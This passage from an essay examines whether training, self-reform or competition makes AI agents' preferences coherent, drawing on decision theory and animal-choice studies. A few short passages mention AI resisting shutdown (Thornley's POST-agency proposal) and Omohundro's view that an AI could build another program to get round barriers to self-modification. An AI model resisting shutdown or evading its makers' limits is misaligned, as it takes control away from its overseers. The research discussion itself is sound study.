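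Yudkowsky answered that limiting how much a system can attend to is one obvious way to reduce the danger, but that the limit might not hold. Citing figures from memory, he said that Transformer-XL, a language model, had been trained on stretches of around 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then worked on stretches of around 4,000. Ngo said that a tenfold extension didn't surprise him. Yudkowsky said that after seeing a tenfold extension, he wouldn't be surprised by a hundredfold one either. Ngo said that a hundredfold extension would surprise him a little, but he assumed it would happen eventually.

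Their positions were closer than the exchange suggests. If a tenfold extension is normal, an agent trained on three-day experiments could keep going for a month, and Ngo's example would fail, but an agent trained on three-hour experiments would last about 30 hours, and his example would hold. Neither man's evidence is about preferences, though. An agent can handle a longer text without ranking outcomes consistently, and one that forgets its task does not necessarily have cyclic preferences, although it may well undo its own earlier work.

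Human genes have room for only a small part of what an adult knows, so each generation has to learn most of it again. Ngo argued that if our genes had been able to pass on more, people would be much worse at unfamiliar tasks, and Yudkowsky agreed. Yudkowsky later gave an example of abilities extending far beyond what selection rewarded: people can build nuclear power plants because evolution selected their ancestors for making handaxes and outwitting each other. Ngo replied that this happens only when each generation has to learn new goals. A neural network can keep everything it learns in training, so it has less need to replace particular rules with a general method. If Ngo is right, training a large network should produce less transfer than the human example suggests.

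### What general agents must know about the world

One part of the argument concerns what an agent must know about its surroundings to do well in many situations, and researchers have proved versions of it. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a single decision, with a fixed and known measure of success. One of their examples is a doctor who sorts patients by risk and then moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. She knows what has changed, but she can't practise there before making decisions.

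Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent makes the best possible decision after every change of a certain kind, then an observer can work out from its decisions alone how the relevant parts of its environment affect one another. The changes include fixing any variable at some value, shifting it by a set amount, and making such changes at random with any given probability. If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best, the observer can still recover an approximate model, and for small shortfalls the model's error grows in proportion to the shortfall. The result holds for almost all decision problems in which the best decision depends on the environment but doesn't affect it. They expect the result to extend to decisions that do.

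*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the agent's goals rather than its environment. In the paper's setting, the agent's actions do affect what happens next. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which state it is in and can reach any state from any other, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. The agent receives a goal, which may involve several sub-goals in sequence, such as fetching a tool and then repairing a machine. For every goal with up to *n* sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance.

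An observer can then learn how the environment works by giving the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. Suppose that pressing a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. The observer tells the agent to make one of two things happen in 100 presses: either the door opens 30 times or fewer, or it opens more than 30 times. If the two require different first moves, the agent's first move shows which it is aiming for, and a competent agent will aim for the likelier one. By changing the number 30 and seeing where the agent switches, the observer can estimate the probability that the door opens. Richens and colleagues prove that if an action leads to a given state with probability *P*, the error in an estimate of this kind is at most

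√( 2 × *P* × (1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1) × (1 − *δ*)) )

If an agent's chance of success is always at least 90% of the best possible and *P* is one half, the error is at most about 0.24 for goals with up to 11 sub-goals, and about 0.07 for goals with up to 101. So an agent that can pursue longer goals must have learned more about its environment. An agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action needs no model of its environment, since Richens and colleagues also prove that its choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

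The proof assumes the agent can see the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to reach the same conclusion for agents that can see only part of it.

These results support the idea that broad competence requires shared structure. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof requires the agent to do well on only a small set of simple goals, and that the resulting model contains enough information, in principle, for any other task in the same environment. But the requirement is weak for rare events. If an action leads to some state one time in 1,000, the same agent's model, with goals of up to 101 sub-goals, could be off by as much as 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore do well on long goals even if its model is very inaccurate about events that rarely affect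 them.

Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. At every goal length they tested, each agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the assumptions of the proof. The models they recovered from the agents' behaviour were still accurate on average, and more accurate for agents that did well on longer goals. So recovering a good model from an agent's behaviour doesn't show that the agent uses it well in every case. Richens and colleagues also note that their proof shows only that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent plans with it.

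An accurate model of the world also doesn't make an agent's preferences coherent. The 2024 proof fixes the measure of success, and in the 2025 proof someone else supplies the goals, so neither deals with how an agent ranks outcomes for itself. Richens and colleagues avoid assuming that the agent satisfies the axioms of rational choice. The taxi rider could have a perfect map of the Bay Area and know every fare. She would reach each city more reliably, but she would still prefer the next one and pay to keep riding in a circle.

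The theorems bear more directly on beliefs. If an agent's choices reveal nearly correct probabilities, those probabilities nearly obey the rules of probability. But this result covers only the choices the observer used to infer them. A system could act on good estimates when pursuing a goal and still give inconsistent answers when asked how likely things are.

### The case for rules tied to contexts

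Sceptics doubt that selection produces a single ranking of outcomes. According to *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, animals, people and trained systems make decisions by carrying out mental processes that went along with good scores in the past. On this view, a value influences decisions only in some contexts. The essay bases its argument on what these agents are like rather than on the resources coherence requires, and its author calls it low-confidence speculation.

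However, general coherence may take more resources than separate rules for each context. An agent following a context-specific rule only has to recognize the context and produce a good action, while an agent with a consistent ranking has to rank every outcome it might face. 1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer on AI, suggests that a mind with limited computing power becomes coherent only by examining and reforming itself, which leaves less computing power for learning about the world. For example, people who want more influence earn money, take courses and make powerful friends, while people who want to resolve their inner conflicts go on long walks and think about what they really want. 1a3orn adds that people and language models both learn many habits from others long before they can reflect on them, and so end up with a tangle they can't easily understand.

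1a3orn uses "coherent" to mean having no conflicting drives and acting for the same purposes over time, which is broader than freedom from cycles. The trade-off also matters less for an agent that selection shapes from outside, because training can correct a conflict without the agent examining itself. But training does this only where the conflict lowers the score, so the sceptics' argument is strongest for conflicts between contexts that seldom come up together.

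One reply to *Contra “Strong Coherence”* is that influences tied to particular contexts can stop interfering with each other without merging into a single ranking, which suggests an outcome between the two extremes. If a cook's habit of saving money and her habit of buying good ingredients both affect every shopping trip, a conflict between them wastes money every week, and she has a reason to settle it. But if one habit operates only at work and the other only on holiday, they could conflict for years without her losing anything.

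Some people expect longer and more varied tasks to produce coherence even if short tasks do not, because they bring more contexts together. They argue that the task requires coherence, whatever kind of mind carries it out, because a system that keeps changing its aim won't finish a job that takes thousands of steps. *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* makes a similar argument about a system that returns to the same target whatever obstacle it meets. 1a3orn largely accepts that a process has to be coherent to achieve a distant end, but distinguishes the process from the mind that takes part in it. A language model might spend three weeks consistently trying to negotiate the lowest possible price for a buyer. Given a differently worded instruction, the same model might spend the next three weeks pursuing a conflicting aim, without making either negotiation less successful.

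## Whether the agent or its rivals would remove what selection left

An incoherence that training did not penalize can still disappear afterwards. Grace describes three ways this could happen: the agent reforms itself, its makers reform it, or coherent agents outcompete it.

Self-reform could remove more incoherence than selection does, as Omohundro predicted, because an agent can respond to losses that haven't happened yet. He expected a self-improving AI to want to remove all its own irrationalities, as long as this didn't use too many resources. He reasoned that a change to an agent's own software affects everything it does from then on, so even a small improvement can benefit it many times.

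Suppose an agent with the taxi rider's cycle expects to go all the way around it, and lose $150, once in a million choices. If the agent has 10,000 choices left to make, it expects to lose $1.50, so repairing the cycle is worth at most $1.50. If it expects to make a billion choices, perhaps because many copies of it will run, it expects to lose $150,000. Training may have missed the cycle in both cases.

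The agent's own forecast therefore determines which incoherence gets repaired, as the training distribution did before. The agent has a reason to repair an incoherence if it expects to lose more by keeping it than by repairing it. If it wrongly expects never to meet the circuit, it will leave the cycle in place, as training did.

### What an agent needs in order to repair itself

According to Grace, an agent needs some machinery for noticing its incoherence, caring about it and making changes. Under Omohundro's proviso, the change must also be worth the resources it takes.

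An agent can notice incoherence in its preferences most easily when it can list its options. With 100 options, a computer can quickly check all 161,700 sets of three for cycles. But an agent may also rank the same two outcomes differently depending on how a question is worded, and nobody can list every wording. A language model that reasons before it answers might catch such conflicts, but we would have to measure how often it does.

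The agent also has to mind the conflict. The taxi rider has a reason to, since she wants money and each circuit costs her $150. But giving up any of her three preferences would stop the circuits, so wanting money doesn't determine which one she should give up. San Jose becomes her favourite city if she stops preferring Berkeley to San Jose, while giving up one of the others would make it Berkeley or San Francisco. Grace concedes that there may be no right way to correct incoherent preferences, and that an incoherent creature may have no reason, by its own standards, to want reform.

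Bales gives an example in which an agent might not remove its own incoherence. An AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it is designing a successor. If it gives the successor the consistent ranking A, B, C, the successor will pay to get A instead of C, even though the original AI prefers C to A. Every other way of breaking the cycle has the same drawback for a different pair.

*AI prediction case study 5* raises a related worry about agents that maximize expected utility. Such an agent will sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in what the function includes. An agent that doesn't fully understand its own values could reasonably fear losing some of them for good if it committed to such a function.

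Grace expects most reforms to be modest. If a creature is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red ball, it will more likely settle on twelve than develop a wish to ride a dolphin. This is plausible for conflicts about how much of one thing to trade for another, but the taxi rider has no middle value to settle on.

To reform itself, an agent needs the ability to change as well as the desire. A language model in ordinary use can't rewrite its own weights, although it can keep notes or follow a rule it has written for itself. Omohundro doubted that such barriers would stop a sufficiently intelligent system, since it could build another program to do what it couldn't do itself. But his argument assumes that the system already wants to reform.

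### Why people seldom do it

People are an obvious test of Omohundro's prediction, because they can notice their own inconsistencies and sometimes try to resolve them. He cited the human self-improvement industry, which he valued at $8 billion at the time, as a sign of how strong the urge to improve oneself is. The case study counts people as evidence against his prediction. Financial traders probably come closest to maximizing an expected value, but only at work. Many people reject high-powered careers. Some distrust cleverness, like the Puritan John Cotton, who warned that learning and wit made people fitter to act for Satan.

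Most of these examples are weak evidence of incoherence. Someone who ranks leisure above power is consistent when she turns down a promotion. A commenter on the case study objected that people have short working lives and spend much of them learning, a constraint that hardly any AI would face. Another said that trading some rationality for pleasure is not a counterexample if rationality was only a means to other ends.

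Grace's example of people's stubborn answers to the Allais paradox is better evidence, since those choices do conflict. She infers that the forces for coherence have not been strong enough to make humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. But she warns against assuming that AI would be as slow, because computers have quickly done things that took humans that long, and because how hard it is to reform depends on the tools available. She adds that some apparent incoherence may have been useful, for example if hypocrisy helps social animals. Humans are therefore evidence that intelligence is not enough for self-repair, but they are a poor guide to a program that can easily edit itself.

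The case study's argument about small losses doesn't depend on human biology. People buy overpriced extended warranties and fall for marketing gimmicks, but they don't generally lose money repeatedly to the same blatant trick. An agent has no reason to find small avoidable losses intolerable unless it already maximizes expected utility.

The agent may also have an easier remedy than removing the incoherence. Someone who wastes $30 a year on warranties could save it by rethinking her whole attitude to risk, but deciding never to buy another warranty would save the same amount with much less effort. That decision would leave her attitude to risk unchanged, and it may still distort how she invests her pension.

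### A rule that prevents losses without completing preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes a more general rule of this kind in *There are no coherence theorems*. He discusses completeness, the axiom that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

Suppose someone can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. No complete ranking can describe her, because the album would have to rank level with both the egg and the egg plus a dollar, yet she prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone.

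A gap can lead to a loss. Suppose she starts with the egg and a dollar. She may well swap them for the album, since she doesn't prefer what she has. She may then swap the album for the egg alone, which would leave her a dollar poorer than when she started.

Thornley's rule prevents this by forbidding an agent to choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This doesn't go against any of her preferences, because she never preferred the egg to the album. She therefore avoids the loss without closing the gap in her preferences.

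Thornley also proves that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, given three assumptions: its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule excludes B because the agent prefers A to B. This would force the agent to act against its preferences only if it also preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, it would prefer A to C, so it would have foreseen that both later options were worse than A and would have taken A.

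The proof is less reassuring for agents that can't foresee what will happen. Thornley argues that a loss would then reflect the agent's ignorance, not a defect in its preferences. That is a fair point about rationality, but selection penalizes the loss whatever caused it. The agent also has to remember what it turned down, which a language model can't do across conversations if it has no record of earlier ones.

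The rule is much less attractive for cycles. If the taxi rider follows it, she takes the first ride to San Francisco and then refuses to go on to San Jose, because she likes San Jose less than the Berkeley she left. This stops her from going round in circles, but she must act against her preference for San Jose over San Francisco. A commenter on Thornley's post proved that if an agent would pay a fixed price for each switch and nobody can money-pump it, then it has no cycles of this kind. Thornley accepted the proof and replied that it does not bear on completeness.

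In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson examines whether such arguments can show that rationality requires following expected utility theory. Each argument concerns an otherwise rational agent that would fall into a money pump even though it knew what was coming. Thornley's rule is an answer to the argument for completeness, and Thornley notes that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness.

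Some departures from the axioms may not expose an agent to a sure loss. Bales gives the example of an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any chance of a particular outcome, however tiny the chance. This agent violates the axiom of continuity, but it gets a slightly lower risk for its penny. Avoiding money pumps would therefore give an AI no reason to change this preference.

### Whether the gaps would close anyway

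John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with gaps can do better by closing them. They imagine choosing a pizza together, with each able to veto a swap. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. These vetoes can leave them stuck with mushroom, although both prefer pepperoni.

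Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability. With the right probabilities, both gain, because they end up with pepperoni more often, mushroom less often and anchovy as often as before. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a single agent with such gaps likewise has an incentive to complete its preferences.

The gain depends on the pair refusing any swap that either dislikes, even when it might lead to something both would like. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it is odd for their traders to ignore the future when they swap pizzas but consider it when they sign the contract. They suggest that a designer, evolution or gradient-based training might supply the foresight instead. Selection would then close the gap, but only if the missed swaps lowered the score.

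*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) disputes their conclusion with a formal version of Thornley's idea, in which the agent compares whole plans and never picks one worse than a plan that is or was available. Such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance affects the outcome.

The agent might still come to behave as if its preferences were complete, since each option it turns down limits what it can choose later. The article proves a limit on how far this can go for agents that meet options they had never imagined. If the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two options within a group but none across groups, then it can still choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are groups. The proof assumes transitive preferences and no chance events.

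Wentworth replied that once such an agent has picked a plan, it acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. For practical purposes, he cares about what the agent does, not which other plans it could have picked. The disagreement is partly about whether to observe one run or many. In a single run, the woman chooses the album and then refuses every swap, which looks consistent. Over many restarts, she would sometimes take the album and sometimes the egg, with or without the extra dollar. An agent can therefore behave consistently within each run, and lose nothing, while its choices across runs still fit no complete ranking.

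### Makers with their own reasons

An AI's makers have an incentive to fix whatever leaves them worse off, which may or may not be incoherence. In one of Grace's examples, you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI then buys you one for $15 because it values red balls more highly on Tuesdays. The AI's preferences are consistent, since a ball on Tuesday can count as a different outcome from a ball on Wednesday. But between you, you and the AI could have got the ball for $2 less, so you have a reason to change the AI.

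Makers may also want to keep some gaps in an agent's preferences. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training AI agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last the same length of time before shutdown. He proves that, under further conditions, such an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for a longer or shorter time. He argues that it could be useful without resisting shutdown. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, such an agent may have an incentive to close the gaps its makers built in.

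### Rivals that look for weaknesses

Competition can turn an unpenalized incoherence into a penalized one. According to the online essay *Agency and Coherence*, an environment without other agents produces traps at random, so an incoherent agent loses only when it happens to meet one. Coherent rivals, however, look for its weaknesses because they can take its resources.

A rival who learns about an agent's incoherence can greatly increase the agent's losses. Suppose the taxi rider would normally meet the full circuit once in a million choices, but a rival learns about her cycle and arranges it once in every hundred. Her average loss per choice rises 10,000-fold, to $1.50. Her preferences haven't changed, but a situation that was too rare to matter is now common because the rival profits from it.

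A rival also has no reason to spend more on finding a cycle than it could gain by exploiting it. The rider has only $500, so nobody would spend $1,000 to discover her cycle. Software is more exposed, because if 1,000 copies of the same program each control $500, a cycle found in one copy puts $500,000 at risk. But the program's owner can block the trades or refuse to deal with that rival, which would leave the program's preferences unchanged. Experiments with people can show how much they lose to such offers and whether they learn to refuse them.

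Bales doubts that competition removes every inconsistency. Besides company boards, he points to democracies, which survive alongside rival states even though their preferences can form a cycle as governing parties change. The case study also suggests that groups may agree to tolerate some irrationality for the sake of cohesion. Bales thinks it more defensible to expect competition to make an AI more coherent mainly where others are likely to exploit its incoherence.

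An incoherent agent may also win by being faster. A commenter on *Agency and Coherence* compared a coherent agent that takes one unit of time per step with an incoherent one that takes 0.99 units but makes a mistake on 1% of steps. If a single mistake loses the race, the faster agent wins whenever it makes none. Its chance of making none over n steps is 0.99^n, which stays above one half for up to 68 steps. In longer races the coherent agent is more likely to win. The commenter added that the calculation no longer holds once a coherent agent can exploit the other's mistakes.

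*Agency and Coherence* describes most machine learning models as training alone, which puts less pressure on them than a world of scheming rivals would. Developers could create that pressure early by training AI systems against each other. But a more capable rival that a system meets after training might find weaknesses that its training rivals missed.

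## Animals and people outside the conditions they evolved in

Natural selection has acted on animals' choices for hundreds of millions of years. If it removes only the incoherence that it penalizes, animals should choose consistently in situations that their ancestors often faced and that affected survival, and less consistently in new ones. Biologists use the term "evolutionary mismatch" for a trait that worked well in an organism's ancestral environment but works badly in a new one. An animal's inconsistency could be a mismatch of this kind if it results from a rule that works well in the wild.

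The best-known examples of mismatch in people aren't inconsistencies, though. A taste for sweet food led our ancestors to ripe fruit, and now it leads people to eat too much sugar. Contraception lets people satisfy sexual desire without having children. Like love and friendship, these desires show only that people want things other than to spread their genes. To find out whether selection leaves incoherence behind, researchers have to look for choices that conflict with each other.

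### Choices that change when a third option appears

Biologists often test an animal's consistency by offering it two good options and then adding a worse one, called a decoy. Suppose an animal chooses A 60 times in 100 and B 40 times. After a decoy is added, it chooses the decoy 10 times in 100. Under the constant-ratio rule, it should divide the other 90 choices in the same proportion as before, 54 to A and 36 to B. Under a weaker rule, regularity, adding an option should never make the animal choose an old option more often. If it now chooses A 70 times, it breaks both rules, and the value it puts on A seems to depend on the other options available.

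Shafir, Waite and Smith (2002) ran this test in *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*. The jays chose between tubes that differed in how much food they held and how far in the bird had to go to get it. The bees chose between flowers that differed in depth and nectar concentration. In both species, adding an unattractive third option shifted preference towards whichever of the original two resembled it more, which breaks the constant-ratio rule. The jays also chose that original option more often in absolute terms, which breaks regularity.

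Later studies of bees have given less clear results. *Economic foraging in a floral marketplace* describes bumblebees choosing between a flower with more concentrated nectar and one that delivered nectar faster. A decoy designed to favour the faster flower shifted the bees' preference in the expected direction, but a decoy designed to favour the more concentrated flower didn't. Armand (2026), in *No evidence of a decoy effect in bees*, added empty flowers to one of two equally rewarding clusters. Bumblebees did not come to prefer that cluster, and they soon learned to ignore the empty flowers.

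Even an organism without a brain can respond to a decoy. Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, tested a slime mould, a single giant cell that creeps towards food and avoids light, which damages it. According to National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*, the moulds chose a 3% oatmeal mixture in the dark about as often as a 5% mixture under bright light. When the researchers added a decoy, a 1% mixture in the dark, few moulds chose it, but the split between the other two shifted to about 80% for the 3% mixture and 20% for the 5%. Beekman and Latty (2015), in *Brainless but Multi-Headed*, conclude that comparing options with each other, instead of valuing each separately, doesn't require neurons.

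A decoy effect is weaker evidence of incoherence than a cycle, because proportions can shift while the order of preference stays the same. Researchers have found cycles too. Bateson (2002) cites experiments in which grey jays and honeybees, choosing between pairs of foods that differed in two respects, failed to rank them consistently. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that tiny worms, at particular doses of three odours, preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. A population can produce such a cycle even if each worm has a consistent ranking, as Alice, Bob and Carol's committee did, but the researchers ruled this out. However, they adjusted the doses to find a combination that produced the cycle reliably, so the result doesn't show that such cycles are common in worms.

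### Starlings and hunger

Some apparent inconsistencies in an animal's choices come from changes in its state, such as how hungry it is. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) gives the example of a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee right after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Her preferences aren't cyclic, because her appetite has changed between choices. An experimenter can describe the options to a person, but an animal has to learn about them by trying them, which in a feeding experiment means eating. Animals that have learned about different decoys may therefore differ in how hungry they are.

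Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested this explanation on starlings. One option gave more food after a longer wait, and the other gave less food sooner. Both gave half a unit of food per second of waiting. Two decoys each gave a quarter of a unit per second. But the birds had a 60-second gap between feeding opportunities, so the decoy with the larger portion gave them more food over a session.

Six starlings trained with both decoys at different times, with no correction for how much they ate. They tended to favour the larger, later portion more strongly when training with the leaner decoy, although the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Another six went through the same procedure with extra food to make up the difference between the decoys, and their preferences did not detectably change (p = 0.68). In a separate experiment without decoys, extra feeding alone shifted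 starlings' preferences in the way the decoys had seemed to.

A further comparison held hunger constant by looking within a single treatment, where the birds had eaten the same amount overall whether they were choosing between two options or three. The decoy made no significant difference in either group. Only the birds without the correction violated the constant-ratio rule and regularity, and only when the researchers compared choices made under different feeding conditions.

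With six birds in a group, the experiment could easily have missed a small decoy effect. Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim that hunger explains every reported inconsistency, but they show how it could explain others. In an earlier experiment, for example, grey jays' past choices affected how much risk they took for raisins. One group had collected about 62 raisins before the test and the other about 25, so the second group may simply have had more to gain from a large reward.

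### Where animals choose consistently

If penalties remove incoherence, animals should be most consistent in choices where mistakes reduce fitness most. Few choices affect a fruit fly's fitness more directly than choosing a mate. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) offered male flies females from several inbred lines. The males' choices fit a single ranking of the lines, with no cycles, and males that followed the ranking had more offspring.

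In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, monkeys chose between pairs of foods, such as apple, sweet potato and white bread, when hungry and when full. Their choices were more consistent when they were hungry, and one monkey showed several cycles when full. This fits the idea that consistency increases with the stakes, but a full monkey may not care which food it gets, and choosing at random between foods it likes equally can produce a cycle.

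Cycles may also be unusual in general. *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* found no violation of transitivity, and *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* describes such violations as relatively scarce across many human and animal datasets. Selection may have penalized cycles in each of the choices that researchers happened to test, or removing cycles from the important choices may have removed them from the rest. Biologists seldom know how often an animal's ancestors faced each choice, which they would need to know to tell these explanations apart.

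Groups can also be more consistent than their members. Beekman and Latty list individual ants among the animals that decoys affect, yet *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* reports that colonies of house-hunting ants are immune to the effect in some situations. If selection acts mainly on how well a colony chooses its nest, a single ant's inconsistency may do the colony almost no harm, as long as combining many ants' choices cancels it out.

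### Good rules in an unnatural setting

Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues argue in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* (2014) that many puzzling results come from rules that work well in the wild. Natural conditions vary but tend to persist, so food or danger in one place today makes the same more likely nearby or tomorrow. An animal can therefore use what it sees now and saw recently to predict what comes next. Laboratory experiments often remove that connection, but the animal still behaves as though it were there.

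Honeybees that have learned to expect a 50% sugar solution, for example, are more likely to abandon a source when it drops to 20% than bees that have only ever had 20%. In a changing landscape, past conditions help a bee judge how conditions are likely to change, so a bee that has recently had better food may do well to search for more. The difference looks irrational if one considers only the sweetness of the current solution, which is the same for both groups.

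*Irrational choice and the value of information* describes starlings that lost food by preferring an option with signals that revealed whether food was coming over an option with better odds. The option with better odds gave food half the time, but neither of its two signals showed whether food was coming. The starlings understood the odds, because when researchers offered the signals by themselves, the birds chose the signal for food over the two uninformative ones 89% and 83% of the time. They chose the signal for no food only about 5% of the time. So they followed the odds when choosing between signals but not when choosing between options. In the wild, a bird that learns early that no food is coming can search elsewhere. In the experiment it had to wait anyway, so the information was useless.

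This is close to the persistence that the selection argument predicts. Houston, McNamara and Steer make the general point in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* that several rules may do well in the environment where they evolved but differ widely in a new one, such as a laboratory.

Fawcett and colleagues warn that one adaptive explanation doesn't exclude others. An animal might deviate from the best choice because doing so does it almost no harm, or because its nervous system can't do better. Their account predicts that context affects choice more in species that depend on patchy, short-lived food such as fruit and nectar than in grazers with a steady supply, and testing this could help separate the possibilities. Fruit-eating bats changed their preferences when researchers added an option, and frog-eating bats did not in a similar test, but two species are far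 too few to establish a pattern.

### Cycles that help an animal survive

Selection can favour cyclic preferences even in the environment where an animal evolved, so not every inconsistency comes from a mismatch between the animal and its environment. *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) demonstrates this with a model in which an option the animal doesn't take can still be valuable as insurance against bad luck later.

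In a simple example, a bird needs two meals within two days to survive. It can feed at a hedge, in a meadow or at a lake. The hedge has no predators but provides a meal on only 85% of days. The meadow always provides one meal, but the bird has a 10% risk of being killed there. The lake always provides two meals in a day, but the risk is 18%. Places that are open on the first day are also open on the second, and a bird that has had two meals stays at home.

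| Places open | Best place to start | Chance of survival | Next best place to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge and meadow | Meadow | 81% | Hedge (76.5%) |
| Meadow and lake | Lake | 82% | Meadow (81%) |
| Hedge and lake | Hedge | 84.6% | Lake (82%) |
| All three | Hedge | 88.8% | Lake (82%) |

If only the hedge and meadow are open, a bird that finds nothing on the first day can't get two meals on the second, so it does better to risk the meadow on both days. If the lake is also open, a bird that finds nothing at the hedge can go to the lake the next day. The best bird therefore chooses the meadow over the hedge, the lake over the meadow, and the hedge over the lake. Opening the lake also makes it switch from the meadow to the hedge, as a decoy would, although it doesn't go to the lake on the first day.

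McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, show that preference cycles can arise even if an animal is only trying to gain food as fast as possible. They can arise because the options available now help predict whether one will soon disappear or a better one will soon return. According to *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, this model produces inconsistencies only when options may be unavailable in the future. This condition is common in nature but rare in carefully controlled experiments.

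One objection is that such an animal isn't incoherent. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, an online commentary on these results, attributes the changes in preference to the information that the other options convey. The bird in the example always chooses what gives it the best chance of surviving. Its choices are coherent if the outcomes are listed as "alive" and "dead", and they form a cycle only if the outcomes are listed as places to feed on the first day. A biologist who knows what is being selected for would naturally use the first list, but an experimenter who offers pairs of foods usually has only the second.

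The cycle can still do harm when conditions change. If all three places are open on the first day and an experimenter closes the lake overnight, the bird that started at the hedge has a 76.5% chance of surviving, while one that started in the meadow would have had 81%. Selection favoured this inconsistency rather than just failing to remove it, and a score set by majority vote can do the same.

### The Allais choices

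A little algebra shows why no valuation fits both choices in the Allais paradox. If winning nothing is worth zero, taking a sure $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million implies that

value of $1 million > 0.9 × value of $5 million

Dividing both sides by ten gives

0.1 × value of $1 million > 0.09 × value of $5 million

which means that a person who maximizes expected utility should also prefer a 10% chance of $1 million to a 9% chance of $5 million, the reverse of what many people choose. The second pair of gambles is the first pair with every chance of winning cut to a tenth.

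Mismatch might explain the Allais choices, because our ancestors had to learn odds from experience. A hunter who tried one method 20 times would usually notice if it failed one time in ten. But to distinguish a 9% success rate from a 10% rate with reasonable confidence, she would need nearly 7,000 attempts at each. She could therefore do well with a rule like the one the traveller used for hotels, taking the better chance if the difference is noticeable and the bigger prize if it isn't. That rule produces both Allais choices. Stone Age hunters were never given exact probabilities, so selection could hardly have penalized the conflict between the two choices. This explanation is only a conjecture, and others are easy to invent.

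For example, selection might favour some distortion of probabilities directly. Suppose one lineage leaves two offspring per parent in every generation, and another leaves three in good years and one in bad years. Both average two, but after one good and one bad year the steady lineage has multiplied by four and the variable one by three. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* argues that this kind of uncertainty favours pessimistic decision makers, who give bad outcomes more weight than their actual probability.

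Some kinds of pessimism about probabilities produce the Allais choices and others don't, so selection for pessimism allows those choices without predicting them. Suppose someone treats a 90% chance of winning as 82%, a 10% chance as 5.3% and a 9% chance as 4.7%, and values $5 million 1.2 times as much as $1 million. She takes a sure $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million, because 0.82 × 1.2 is slightly less than 1. But she takes a 9% chance of $5 million over a 10% chance of $1 million, because 4.7 × 1.2 is more than 5.3. Someone who squares each probability is also pessimistic, but she chooses consistently across the two pairs whatever value she puts on the prizes.

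### Probabilities and counts

A better-tested mismatch claim concerns people's mistakes with probabilities. Suppose 1% of women in a group have breast cancer, and a test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of women without cancer. Many people conclude that a woman with a positive result probably has cancer. That answer is incoherent if they accept the three numbers, which together imply a chance of about 8%.

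In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage presented the same information as counts. Of 1,000 women, ten have cancer and eight of those ten test positive, while about 95 of the 990 women without cancer also test positive. So eight of the 103 women with a positive result have cancer. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies, because a person could collect them by observing one case after another. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that people reasoned correctly in about 16% of cases with the standard probabilities and 46% with the counts.

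In *Are Humans Good Intuitive Statisticians After All?* (1996), Leda Cosmides and John Tooby reported a larger improvement on a similar medical problem, from 12% correct to 76%. They argued that our ancestors met events one at a time and remembered how often they happened, so the mind evolved to reason about counts. On this view, percentages about single events are a new format that the mind handles badly.

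The improvement has held up, but most people still fail. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs estimated that about 4% of people solved such problems when given probabilities and about 24% when given natural frequencies. If evolution had equipped people to reason well with counts, more than a quarter of them would probably succeed. But written counts are also new to our species, and people who have seen the cases themselves might do better.

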